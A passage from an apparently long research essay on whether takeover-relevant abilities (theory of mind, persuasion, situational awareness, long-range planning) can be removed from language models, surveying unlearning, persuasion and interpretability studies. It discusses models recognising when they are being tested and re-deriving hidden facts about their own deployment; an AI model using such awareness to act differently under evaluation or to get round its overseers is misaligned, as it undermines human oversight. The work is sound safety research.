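In a trained model, a high score roughly indicates high curvature, so changing that weight should do a lot of damage. In each weight matrix, the researchers selected the small share $\kappa$ of weights with the highest scores. Changing all of them made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text, so the researchers scored the weights again on web pages and left unchanged those that also ranked near the top on that text. They set the remaining selected weights to the average of the other weights in the matrix.

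They tried values of $\kappa$ from 0.0002 to 0.005 per cent and reported the value that reduced theory-of-mind performance the most. The table gives the average score on eight kinds of story for five of the 15 models, along with perplexity on ordinary text.

| Model | Largest share of weights disturbed | Theory-of-mind score, before and after | Perplexity, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.003% | 61.7 → 49.0 | 6.14 → 7.46 |
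| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.0016% | 64.9 → 47.9 | 7.22 → 8.37 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.004% | 66.9 → 43.4 | 6.85 → 8.12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 0.0026% | 38.3 → 38.1 | 7.46 → 8.20 |
| Jamba 1.5 Mini | 0.0004% | 61.8 → 63.4 | 7.77 → 7.67 |

The average drop was about 12 points, excluding Jamba, which has a different design. This figure is somewhat exaggerated because it reflects only the most harmful setting, but disturbing the same number of randomly chosen weights had almost no effect.

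Most of the disturbed models also became much worse at repeating passages word for word, which Wu and colleagues tested with passages of up to 100 tokens, and the decline was greatest on long passages. Most also scored lower on MMLU, with some of the largest drops in subjects such as business ethics. Scores on global facts and school mathematics fell less or even rose, so the models had probably retained their stored knowledge but become worse at using the text in the prompt.

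The control stories, in which somebody tells the character the truth, also suggest that the intervention did broader damage. If it had removed theory of mind and little else, scores on these stories should not have changed. Averaged over the 14 models other than Jamba, they fell from 77 to 59 per cent, about the same relative drop as on the false-belief stories, where scores fell from 41 to 32 per cent. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct improved on one type of false-belief story, from 18.5 to 54.5 per cent, while its score on the matching control fell from 77 to 40 per cent.

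### Damage to the attention layers

Wu and colleagues trace the damage to the way these models keep track of word order. In an attention head, each token has a query vector and a key vector, and a token attends most to the earlier tokens whose keys best match its query. All the models except Jamba use rotary position embedding, which takes the numbers in these vectors two at a time and rotates pair $m$ of the token at position $p$ by the angle

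$$\theta(p,m) = p\,b^{-2m/d},$$

where $d$ is the length of the vector and $b$ is a large constant. Later pairs rotate more slowly, and the strongest activity tends to collect in a few of these slow pairs. The sensitive weights cluster around the same pairs.

Many heads also send most of their attention to the first token of a text when they don't need it elsewhere, a pattern called an attention sink. Disturbing the weights shifted more than 30 per cent of the sinks in layer 10. Where sinks moved, the average angle between the queries and the first token's key widened from 66.5 to 69.2 degrees. This weakened the match between them, and some of the attention went to the wrong tokens. One head in Llama 3 8B that had attended to small words such as "the" and "of" began attending to commas.

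The results for Jamba, which does not use rotary embedding, give some support to this account. None of the settings lowered its score, even though it could answer questions about the stories about as well as the other models. But Jamba also differs from those models in other ways, which may explain the result.

The intervention therefore seems to have damaged a part that nearly every task uses. A model that cannot find the sentence about the drawer can't say where James will look or summarise the story properly. This is entanglement in the sense that the tasks share a component step. It does not show that whatever a model uses specifically to track beliefs is inseparable from its other abilities, because the researchers spared only the weights that mattered most for predicting ordinary text. A fairer search would also spare the weights needed for repeating a passage and for answering the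 control stories, then test whether disturbing the rest still harmed false-belief reasoning. Research on how models track characters' beliefs, such as *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), might suggest a better target.

Wu and colleagues did not test how quickly retraining would restore the scores. It would presumably be quick, because so few weights had changed.

### Persuasion without a removal experiment

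Nobody seems to have published an attempt to unlearn persuasion or to filter it out of a model's training data. The closest experiment is Tang and Khanna's on lying under pressure, and a few steps of retraining largely reversed its effect.

Two studies examine persuasion in language models without trying to remove a model's ability to persuade. Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, found a small set of attention heads through which persuasive text leads a model to a wrong answer, and edited them to make the model less susceptible. The edit did not change the model's own ability to persuade people. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025) trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activity to recognise persuasion strategies and the point in a conversation where the listener is persuaded. The study used these classifiers only for analysis, though a developer might use them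 to find a direction in the model's internal activity to steer against.

The best available evidence comes from experiments on what makes models persuasive. If models persuade mostly by supplying relevant facts and clear arguments, removing that ability would also make them worse at explaining and giving advice. But if the ability comes mostly from a late stage of training, a developer could skip that stage.

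### Size, training and personal information

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran the largest of these experiments. Nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models, which had instructions to argue for a given position. The participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after. Compared with a control group, the average conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points. The researchers varied several possible sources of this effect:

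| Change | Extra movement in opinion |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in pretraining | 1.6 points |
| Newer instead of older version of GPT-4o | 3.5 points |
| Reward model choosing the replies of open models | 2.3 points |
| Reward model choosing the replies of commercial models | 0.6 points |
| Fine-tuning open models on persuasive conversations | 0.3 points (not significant) |
| Giving the model personal information | 0.4 points |
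| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 points |

The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size and differed in their post-training. On the estimated trend, a hundredfold increase in computation would add only 3.2 points, slightly less than OpenAI's undisclosed changes to post-training added. This is the best evidence that persuasiveness comes from post-training.

The reward model is weaker evidence for that view than it looks. Hackenburg and colleagues trained it on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change a person's mind. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised a small Llama model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older GPT-4o, without changing the Llama model's weights. Llama must already have been writing the more persuasive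 replies some of the time, so a developer who withheld this kind of training would leave the ability in place.

The evidence on fine-tuning is conflicting. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) had 835 Americans read texts on ten political issues. Texts from a Llama model fine-tuned on persuasive arguments changed attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations more than texts from the same model before that step. A further round of preference training added almost nothing. However, the researchers had first trained the model on conspiracy websites to overcome its refusal to write persuasively, and some of the later gain may have come from repairing damage this did to its writing. In the same study, texts by GPT-4 persuaded people no better than a neutral text did, which is hard to reconcile with the British results. Most people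 may be hard to persuade with a text they only read.

Personal information did little to make the models more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models participants' starting opinions and their reasons for them, and in some versions details such as age and party. No method of using this information added more than one point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

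*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, a study of 900 people, supports the other side. According to Dalmiere and colleagues, GPT-4 with personal information had 81.2 per cent higher odds of persuading somebody than a human without it. That figure combines the effect of the information with the difference between GPT-4 and a human.

Giving models personal information about people has only a small effect on persuasion, which suggests that models don't persuade mainly by working out what each individual thinks. Removing theory of mind might therefore reduce political persuasion less than one would expect. This evidence is indirect, because people reveal a lot about themselves in conversation anyway. GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, which may be because it adapted to the person or just because it had more room for arguments.

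### Taking the facts away

Hackenburg and colleagues tested eight persuasion strategies, and telling the model to use facts and evidence worked best. Telling it to appeal to the listener's moral values worked less well than simply telling it to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more movement in opinion. The number of claims accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasion across all conditions, and 75 per cent among models post-trained by their own developers.

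These figures are correlations, and a model that argues well might also happen to mention more facts. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested the effect of facts more directly by telling models to avoid facts, evidence and reasoned argument. Before Canada's 2025 election, this reduced the shift toward Mark Carney from 4.55 to 2.01 points and the shift toward Pierre Poilievre from 5.15 to 2.51. In Poland, it reduced the shift toward Rafał Trzaskowski from 5.24 to 1.90 and the shift toward Karol Nawrocki from 5.17 to 0.40, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Without facts, the model arguing for Nawrocki pushed his own supporters about 3 points toward his opponent.

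*Just the facts*, an experiment with 1,297 people, found that conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories even when the model offered factual information without otherwise trying to persuade. When the model tried to persuade without presenting any counter-evidence, the conversations had no effect. Unlearning persuasive technique while keeping factual explanation would therefore have removed little of this effect. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, the conversations worked just as well when participants believed they were talking to a human expert.

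*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with skilled people, including world champions in competitive debating. The models moved opinion 4.6 points further than the elite debaters did. The models' replies averaged 294 words and came almost instantly, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half.

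When the researchers limited a model's replies to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, which eliminated its advantage over debaters who had practised against it. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims closely predicted persuasive effect ($R^2 = 0.89$).

A developer could impose a limit like this on a public chatbot without altering the model, and the experiment gives some idea of what users would lose. Participants' ratings of how much they had learned and of how strong the arguments were each fell by about 12 points out of 100. Their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by only 6 or 7. Even with this noticeable loss of explanation, the limited model was still as persuasive as the practised debaters.

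### False claims

Lying is a more promising target for removal than persuasion in general, because models do not seem to need false claims to persuade. In the 2025 experiments, a large Llama model told to make up information made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Fine-tuning the open models on successful conversations raised the share of accurate claims by about 5 percentage points and barely changed how persuasive the models were. A developer could therefore train a model to be more accurate without making it worse at explaining things.

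That would protect people from being misled, but not from being persuaded. In the 2026 study, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

### Getting people to act

Facts appear to matter less for getting people to act than for changing their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask people to sign real petitions using their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, a conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The strategies that produced the most signatures differed from those that changed opinions most. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions, but it raised signing by 16.2 points, the least of the eight strategies.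 Helping people plan when and how to act raised it by 21.2 points, and combining all the methods raised it by 23.7.

This weakens the argument that removing persuasion must damage explanation, because some of the techniques that prompt action are not explanations. But the gap between the best and worst strategies was only 7.5 points, so removing one technique would reduce the effect only slightly. The techniques also have good uses. For example, someone who wants to start exercising might ask a model to help them plan when and how to do it.

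### Leaving out the training

Post-training seems to make models more persuasive largely by making them supply more claims, so training and facts are not really competing explanations. When told to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation. The reward model also led the open models to make more claims.

The newer GPT-4o also made a smaller share of accurate claims than the older one, by about 12.5 percentage points, so OpenAI would have had good reason to leave out whatever training caused the change, if it could identify it. But the same training may have made the model more forthcoming in ordinary answers, and leaving it out would have lowered the model's persuasive effect only from about 11.8 points to 8.6. Someone could recover some of that difference by instructing the model to use facts, or by training a reward model if they had enough conversations.

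The small Llama model had only been fine-tuned for general conversation, yet it moved opinion by about 6 points, so most of the ability seems to develop before any training aimed at persuasion. A developer could still train a model to present both sides of an issue. This would limit one-sided advocacy without reducing the model's ability to explain, but it would change only the model's disposition, not its ability to persuade.

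## A model's knowledge of its own situation

Strategic awareness looks like a better target for removal than persuasion, because much of it consists of facts. Some are about the model itself. TakeOverBench's *Situational Awareness*, part of a site that tracks test scores, lists which company trains the model, where its servers are, who provides feedback and who has administrative access. Other facts are about the world around the model, such as how companies make decisions, what a court can order and what money can buy.

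Facts about the model appear in a small share of documents, and those documents use words that are rare elsewhere, such as "fine-tuning." Hazardous biology has the same features, which made filtering it work. Tice and colleagues used a keyword list to filter out text about AI, but they tested their models' choices rather than the models' knowledge of themselves.

Facts about institutions and power are a much worse target for removal, because they appear throughout news, history, law and many novels. A model without them could not explain an election. The model's knowledge of itself is therefore the realistic target. The main difficulty is that a model may infer facts about itself that it was never given.

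### Deleting a conclusion but not its premises

Suppose a company called Acme makes an assistant called Aria, and wants the model not to know that users' ratings shaped it. Three facts matter:

- A: Acme uses users' ratings to train Aria.
- B: This model is Aria.
- C: Users' ratings shaped this model.

A and B together imply C. If Acme deletes only C, the model can work it out again whenever the question comes up.

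Acme could delete the model's knowledge of how Acme uses ratings, but then the model could not explain this to a customer. A model that knows how companies usually train assistants could also easily guess how Acme uses them. Deleting the model's knowledge that it is Aria fails as soon as somebody writes "You are Aria" at the top of the prompt.

Weakening the model's ability to infer would work, but it would severely damage the model's other reasoning. The step from A and B to C is ordinary substitution. If this model is Aria, then whatever is true of Aria is true of this model. Applying a tax rule to a particular taxpayer takes the same step. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026), a benchmark for recovering deleted facts through standard rules of inference, includes substitution among its rules.

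Acme could also try to block only this inference and leave all others alone. If it worked, this would do the least harm to the model's other abilities, but the model would have to learn an exception to a rule it uses everywhere else. That exception may turn out too broad or too shallow. Tang and Khanna ran into both problems when they cut the link between social pressure and lying.

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, give the general condition. Let $K$ be the facts a model knows, $R$ a set of rules of inference, and $\Omega(K,R)$ everything that follows from $K$ by those rules. Removing the facts $U$ "deeply" unlearns a fact $k$ only if

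$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U,\, R).$$

The test used an invented family tree with 400 relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 people. If Wyatt Ross's father is Xavier Ross, and Camila Flores's husband is Xavier Ross, then under the test's rules Wyatt is Camila's child. With 48 such rules, making one relationship impossible to deduce could require removing more than ten other facts.

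The researchers taught these facts to four models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, then tried four unlearning methods on 55 relationships, one at a time. Gradient ascent could remove a single relationship with little damage. But no method could remove 80 per cent of the facts that had to go to prevent the relationship from being inferred and still keep 80 per cent of the others. The best result kept 77 per cent of the others, and most of the damage was to other family relationships. These figures are based on what follows logically from the remaining facts, which a small model may not actually infer.

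*Making LLMs Truly Forget* proposed cutting the smallest set of links that closes the routes, and tried this on two larger models. The targets were 100 facts from the Harry Potter books, chosen because many routes led to them. The forgetting score is 0 if the routes are as strong as before and 1 if the model has lost at least one fact on every route. The table shows results for one of five unlearning methods, which also trains on a retain set.

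| Model and facts removed | Forgetting score | Answers on nearby facts unchanged | Reasoning test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, targets only | 0.56 | 95% | 88% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, all supporting facts found | 0.95 | 61% | 88% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, smallest cut | 0.88 | 89% | 89% |
| Gemma4-31B, targets only | 0.39 | 93% | 78% |
| Gemma4-31B, all supporting facts found | 1.00 | 20% | 66% |
| Gemma4-31B, smallest cut | 0.58 | 84% | 74% |

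The smallest cut worked well on Qwen but left many routes open on Gemma. This may be partly because the method can only cut routes that its search finds. On Gemma, the search found 1,376 valid routes, while a map built from the books contained 2,794. Forgetting also weakened as the number of targets grew. On Qwen, the average score across the five methods fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200. A developer who wanted to hide a model's situation from it would probably have many targets, and would have no novel to build a map from.

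### What models infer from scattered hints

The re-derivation argument matters only if models make such inferences. They can do so when they write out their reasoning, and experiments show that they can sometimes do so without writing out the steps. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) defines out-of-context reasoning as reaching a conclusion that takes real reasoning when the steps do not appear in the text the model is processing. The reasoning may happen while the model computes its answer, or earlier, during training.

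*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) summarises a 2023 experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model on descriptions of fictional chatbots, including one named Pangolin that speaks German. When they prompted the model as Pangolin, it replied in German, applying a fact from the descriptions to its own behaviour.

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a model could infer a fact that no training document stated. They gave five well-known cities code names, such as "City 50337" for Paris, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between these and other cities, with about 5,000 examples per hidden city. They left out every city within 2,000 kilometres of the hidden one so that no single document would reveal the answer. The model then named the hidden city correctly 56 per cent of the time without writing out any reasoning.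 It could also use what it had inferred, assigning 57 per cent probability to the correct local food when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries.

Results on other tasks were more mixed. GPT-3.5, trained on pairs of inputs and outputs, could write down most of 19 simple arithmetic functions but struggled with more complicated ones. When it had to combine two functions it had learned separately, it did only 6 percentage points better than the baseline. Treutlein and colleagues also trained models on single flips of a coin that landed heads either 70 or 80 per cent of the time. The probabilities a model gave for the two answers correctly identified its coin in 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 runs and all eight GPT-4 runs. A statistician would need at least 122 flips to tell the coins apart with 90 per cent confidence. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both attempted.

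Putting up to 200 of the documents in the prompt worked less well than training on them, so the models probably inferred the hidden facts during training rather than by recalling the examples when asked.

This is weaker evidence against filtering than it first appears. The training data contained many hints and almost nothing else, whereas hints in ordinary pretraining data would be scattered among irrelevant documents. Treutlein and colleagues thought 2024 models were unlikely to make the more complex inferences that would matter for safety. The model also already knew Paris well and only had to connect it with a new label, and it could not have named the city without having read about it.

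Unfortunately, self-knowledge often requires this kind of connection. A model that has read about language models needs only to work out that it is one. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports a similar case, in which GPT-4o learned facts about fictitious chatbots and could then infer which of them had produced examples in its later training data. The smaller GPT-4o mini showed no such ability.

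Models can also learn about themselves from their own training, without reading any documents about AI. Some models trained to make risky choices then described themselves as risky. Models trained on insecure code could report that the code they write is insecure, according to the summary in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026). A document filter cannot remove this self-knowledge, because it comes from the behaviour that the developer trained.

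*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) finds that deployed models describe themselves in generic terms and mostly miss how their behaviour differs from that of other models. It attributes this to training that does not reward accurate self-description, and does not conclude that models are incapable of it.

Early models were also poor at combining facts without writing out the steps. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) taught invented facts to models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. The models could combine two of these facts in writing but not silently, though they could sometimes silently combine an invented fact with one learned in pretraining. A filter that removed both premises of an inference might therefore keep a model from drawing it silently, even if fine-tuning later taught the model each premise separately.

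Newer models are much better at combining facts from pretraining without written reasoning, and Evans describes the later tests as a notable update on the early work. One set used two-step questions, such as which element's atomic number equals somebody's age at death, and required an immediate answer. GPT-4 got about 10 per cent right. Gemini 3 Pro, released in late 2025, got 60 per cent right, and 34 per cent of three-step questions. The tests could not completely rule out hidden written reasoning by Gemini, but this uncertainty hardly matters for most questions about removal, because current models are usually allowed to reason in writing.

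Missing facts can also lead to false beliefs. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found in five models that the same mechanism produces both sound and false inferences, because a model learns to associate concepts whether or not one causes the other. In another experiment, a model that had learned to give nineteenth-century names for birds began to behave more generally as if it lived in the nineteenth century. A filtered model might therefore form false beliefs about its situation rather than none, which would make its behaviour harder to predict.

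### What awareness tests measure

The usual test is Stanford AIMS Lab's Situational Awareness Dataset (*SAD*), which has more than 12,000 questions divided into 16 tasks in seven categories. Some tasks test knowledge of facts about language models. Others require a model to predict its own behaviour, recognise text it wrote, or tell whether a prompt comes from testing or from real use.

TakeOverBench lists scores on a shorter version of the test. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, scored 85%, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79%, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 61%, and three Llama 2 chat models scored between 39% and 51%. The strongest models of late 2026 are not listed and have probably passed these scores.

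Better models generally score higher on the test of situational knowledge, but there are exceptions. DeepSeek R1, a strong reasoning model from January 2025, scored only 56 per cent, below the much older GPT-4, so a developer might be able to limit a model's self-knowledge without weakening its reasoning. Training as a chat assistant made no consistent difference in the Llama 2 family. After training, the smallest model scored 8 points lower, the middle one 7 points higher and the largest 1 point higher. Pretraining may therefore supply much of the knowledge the test measures, although most questions are multiple-choice and guessing accounts for part of such low scores.

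R1 ranked quite differently on a broader test, *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which gave 18 models 14,381 questions on four kinds of awareness. R1 came second with 64.2 out of 100, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro with 66.1. The benchmark's definition of situational awareness includes following cause and effect in a story and planning how to stack blocks. Filtering out facts about AI companies could not remove these skills.

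Li and colleagues also gave a selection of the questions to 36 people. The best model scored 66.8, about the same as a group of engineers (66.7), while the median model scored 57.9. Of the abilities compared, the median model beat people only at recognising whether a text belonged to training, testing or real use.

Nobody seems to have published results on either test for a model trained without text about AI, so the scores measure how much current models know but not how much of that knowledge filtering would remove. A filter could presumably lower the scores on factual questions, but a model does not learn to recognise its own writing by reading about AI.

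### Facts in the prompt

A deployed assistant does not have to infer most facts about its situation. Operators commonly put its name, its maker, the date and a list of its tools in the prompt, and a model with a search tool can look up the rest. If $P$ stands for the facts that reach the model this way, the condition for deep unlearning becomes

$$k \notin \Omega\big((K \setminus U)\cup P,\, R\big).$$

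The developer chooses $U$, but users, operators and websites supply $P$. Filtered biology models could use facts from a supplied abstract, and there is no obvious reason why facts about the model itself would be different. Circuit breaking stopped the biology models from using the abstracts, but an assistant that could not process text about itself would also have trouble following instructions about its role.

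A model can sometimes infer from the conversation itself that it is being tested. Fortune (2025), citing Anthropic's system card, reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly guessed this during a test for political sycophancy. The model responded that people do not really change their minds in the way the conversation suggested. It needed to know that testers exist, but the clue came from ordinary knowledge of how people argue.

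Testing a filtered model with and without situational facts in its prompt could show how much the prompt matters. UK Government BEIS's *SAD*, a public implementation of five of the 16 tasks, has variants that supply these facts. If the filtered model did badly without them but matched an unfiltered model once it had them, filtering would have removed knowledge without making the deployed assistant less aware of its situation.

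### Useful work and narrow gaps

Carlsmith thinks systems without such awareness could still do much useful work. This is plausible for translating a manual, proving a theorem or predicting how a protein folds. None of these tasks requires a model to know who trained it, and few require it to know how a government works.

General assistants need more knowledge of their own situation. An assistant has to know that it has no body, that its information may be out of date and which tools it can use, or it will offer help it cannot give. AwarenessBench includes a question about whether it would be more practical for the model to persuade somebody with thoughtful replies or by relying on its charm and beauty. A model that chose charm and beauty would be less strategically aware, but it would also be worse at its job. Advice on business, law or politics also requires knowledge of institutions, so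 filtering that out would make the model useless for much of what people now ask it.

The best reply is that a developer may not need to remove all of this knowledge. According to Carlsmith, a system must be able to recognise a route to power before it can plan to follow it, and even a system that understands its situation may never consider such a plan. Ignorance of a few necessary details could therefore prevent a particular plan, if those details are rare and hard to infer.

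The location of a server and the name of its administrator, for example, are arbitrary facts, so general knowledge gives little help in guessing them. In the invented family tree, the rules connected only the relationships, so they could not be used to deduce a deleted birth year. Even when the hidden cities were as famous as Paris and Tokyo, with thousands of hints for each, GPT-3.5 gave the wrong name 44 per cent of the time on average.

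Filtering out details about a model's situation helps only if the model cannot look them up, so it must be combined with limits on what the model can read. Those limits are easy to set for a model that designs enzymes and receives only protein sequences, but much harder for an assistant that answers a company's email, because it may have to consult the staff directory.

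## Long-range planning

A model that knows how to gain power still has to carry out many steps to do so. Weakening its ability to plan far ahead might therefore make that knowledge much less dangerous, while leaving the model able to explain an election or a company's accounts.

No published experiment seems to have tried to remove long-range planning from a language model. The closest is *Trajectory Unlearning on LLM-based Agents* (2026), which makes an agent forget chosen sequences of actions, such as poisoned or outdated ones, but preserves its ability to complete the task. That aim is almost the opposite, because an agent that can still reach the goal by another route has kept its ability to plan.

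*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) divides a long task into planning, which is deciding which steps to take and in what order, and execution, which is carrying them out. A model that lost either ability would fail at long projects, so a developer could try to remove either one.

### Making each step less reliable

Execution is easier to analyse. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability $p$, its errors are independent of one another, and it never repairs them. It then completes $n$ steps with probability $p^n$. Sinha and colleagues define the model's horizon as the number of steps at which its chance of success falls to a chosen level $s$:

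$$H_s(p) = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

| Reliability per step | Steps at which success falls to one half | Success on 10 steps | Success on 100 steps | Success on 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 99% | 69 | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% |

Lowering per-step reliability from 99.9 to 99 per cent makes a thousand-step task practically impossible for a model that used to finish it more than a third of the time. On a ten-step task, the failure rate rises from about one in a hundred to about one in ten. Performance falls far more on long tasks than on short ones, as the developer intended, but few customers would accept ten times as many failures in everyday use. No choice of $p$ avoids this problem, because a model that completes ten-step tasks at least 99 per cent of the time will also complete tasks of about 690 steps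 at least half the time.

The half-success horizon, the number of steps a model can complete without error half the time, is roughly 0.69 divided by its error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Sinha and colleagues use this to explain how small gains per step can produce the growth measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI agents. METR found that the length of software task that leading models complete half the time was doubling every seven months. To cancel one doubling, a developer would have to double the model's error rate.

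Error correction makes unreliability less effective as a safeguard. If a model catches and repairs nine in ten of its errors, 99 per cent reliability effectively becomes 99.9 per cent. The developer could try to remove the model's ability to notice mistakes, but that would make uncorrected errors ten times as common in short tasks too.

Someone other than the model can also correct its errors. If a person divides a thousand-step task into 100 pieces of ten steps and checks each piece before going on, the model with 99 per cent reliability succeeds on 90.4 per cent of its attempts at a piece. Finishing all the pieces therefore takes about 111 attempts on average. If the checks are reliable, the long task is possible again for about 11 per cent more work. Programmers can make such checks by running tests on each part of a program. Errors in a negotiation or a political strategy may not show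 until much later, so unreliability would limit those plans more than it would limit programming.

Real models do not have a constant error rate. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task supplies both the plan and the knowledge, so it tests only execution. All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time, but the accuracy of the best model in this part of the study, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50 per cent within 15 turns.

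The models' own mistakes were part of the cause. When the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns to include more wrong answers, the models did worse at turn 100. Larger models handled long records better but were still sensitive to errors in them. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning and suggest that it comes from training models to produce the most likely continuation of a text, because a record full of mistakes is likely to continue with another mistake.

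This weakness is more attractive for a developer to preserve because it hurts performance on long tasks but hardly affects short ones. However, versions of Qwen3 trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not have it, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Withholding that training would probably also remove much of the model's reasoning ability. A user could also get around the weakness by removing earlier turns from the prompt, which reduced it in models without the training.

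Written reasoning also increased the number of steps a model could execute in one turn. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add up the numbers for more than six words at once. With it, GPT-5 managed 2,176 words at 80 per cent accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Those models date from 2025, and newer ones have almost certainly passed these counts. Keeping a running total is much simpler than managing a project, which may have several good plans and mistakes that are easy to undo.

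### Look-ahead in chess and Sokoban

The other target is the mechanism that chooses steps in advance. Researchers have located such mechanisms in networks that play games.

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a search program. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network alone in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). Without search, the network chooses a move in a single pass over the board. They collected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves and a weaker version does not. Because the network keeps separate internal activity for each of the 64 squares, they could replace the activity for one square with activity from a slightly different board position.

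In a sequence where White moves, Black replies and White moves again, disturbing the square where White's second move would land had an average effect equivalent to reducing the network's probability of finding the correct first move from 50 to 13 per cent. The most influential other square, excluding the first move's destination and the square the researchers had altered, had an effect equivalent to a fall from 50 to about 37 per cent.

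One attention head often carried information from the later move's square back to the earlier one's. The researchers set one number in its attention pattern to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this did at least as much damage as a fall from 50 to 18 per cent. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play.

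Planning can therefore depend on a connection narrow enough to cut. Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles likely to need look-ahead and do not claim that the network uses look-ahead in every position. If the network often plays by simpler rules, cutting the connection might leave much of its ordinary play intact.

A bad move does not prove that the network failed to look ahead. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found 8,648 chess puzzles where the right move appeared in the network's middle layers but was not its final choice. Look-ahead was working normally in these positions, but the last layers favoured safer play. In a general set of puzzles, 57 per cent of the lost solutions involved a sacrifice, compared with 26 per cent of the puzzles the network solved. Steering the network away from safer play recovered 71.7 per cent of the lost solutions.

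A language model that stops producing ambitious plans after an intervention might only have become more cautious. A developer would have to examine its internals or retrain it to find out whether it had lost the ability to make such plans.

The closest thing to a removal experiment used Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error, with no built-in model of its rules. They could read where the network would later push each box from its internal activity. They saw routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and change when a route turned out to be blocked.

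They then edited these plans by adding activity that represented a longer route. This made the player walk the longer route in up to 98.8 per cent of specially built levels and push a box the long way round in up to 80.6 per cent. Random edits of similar size at the same layer succeeded 28 per cent of the time for walking and 4 per cent for pushing.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, disabled the plans in a network of the same design. The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each a grid laid over the board, and the researchers identified 59 that store future moves. Erasing what those 59 channels had carried over from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, while doing the same to the other 37 cut it by 10.5 per cent. Erasing a random 37 of the planning channels still cut it by 41.3 per cent, so the larger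 number of planning channels alone does not explain the difference.

Planning in this network was easy to find and to damage, but it took up most of the network's memory. The network also only plays Sokoban, so the experiment could not show whether unrelated abilities would survive the damage. The researchers also strengthened the connections that extend a path by a factor of 1.4, and the network solved a level on a 40-by-40 board after training only on 10-by-10 boards. Weakening the same connections might shorten its plans without eliminating them, which is close to what a developer would want from a language model.

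These findings may not extend far beyond games. Sokoban and chess are played on a board, and the networks store each part of a plan at the position that represents the square where it will happen. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a network trained on a small version of Pac-Man and in a network of a different design, but they leave open whether a general agent can learn to plan in a general environment.

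### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Researchers have mostly studied planning in language models through rhyme, because a poet who wants to end a line on a certain word has to prepare for it. Earlier work examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The model represented "rabbit" before it began the second line, then wrote a line that led up to that word. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the line more often ended in "habit", with different words before it.

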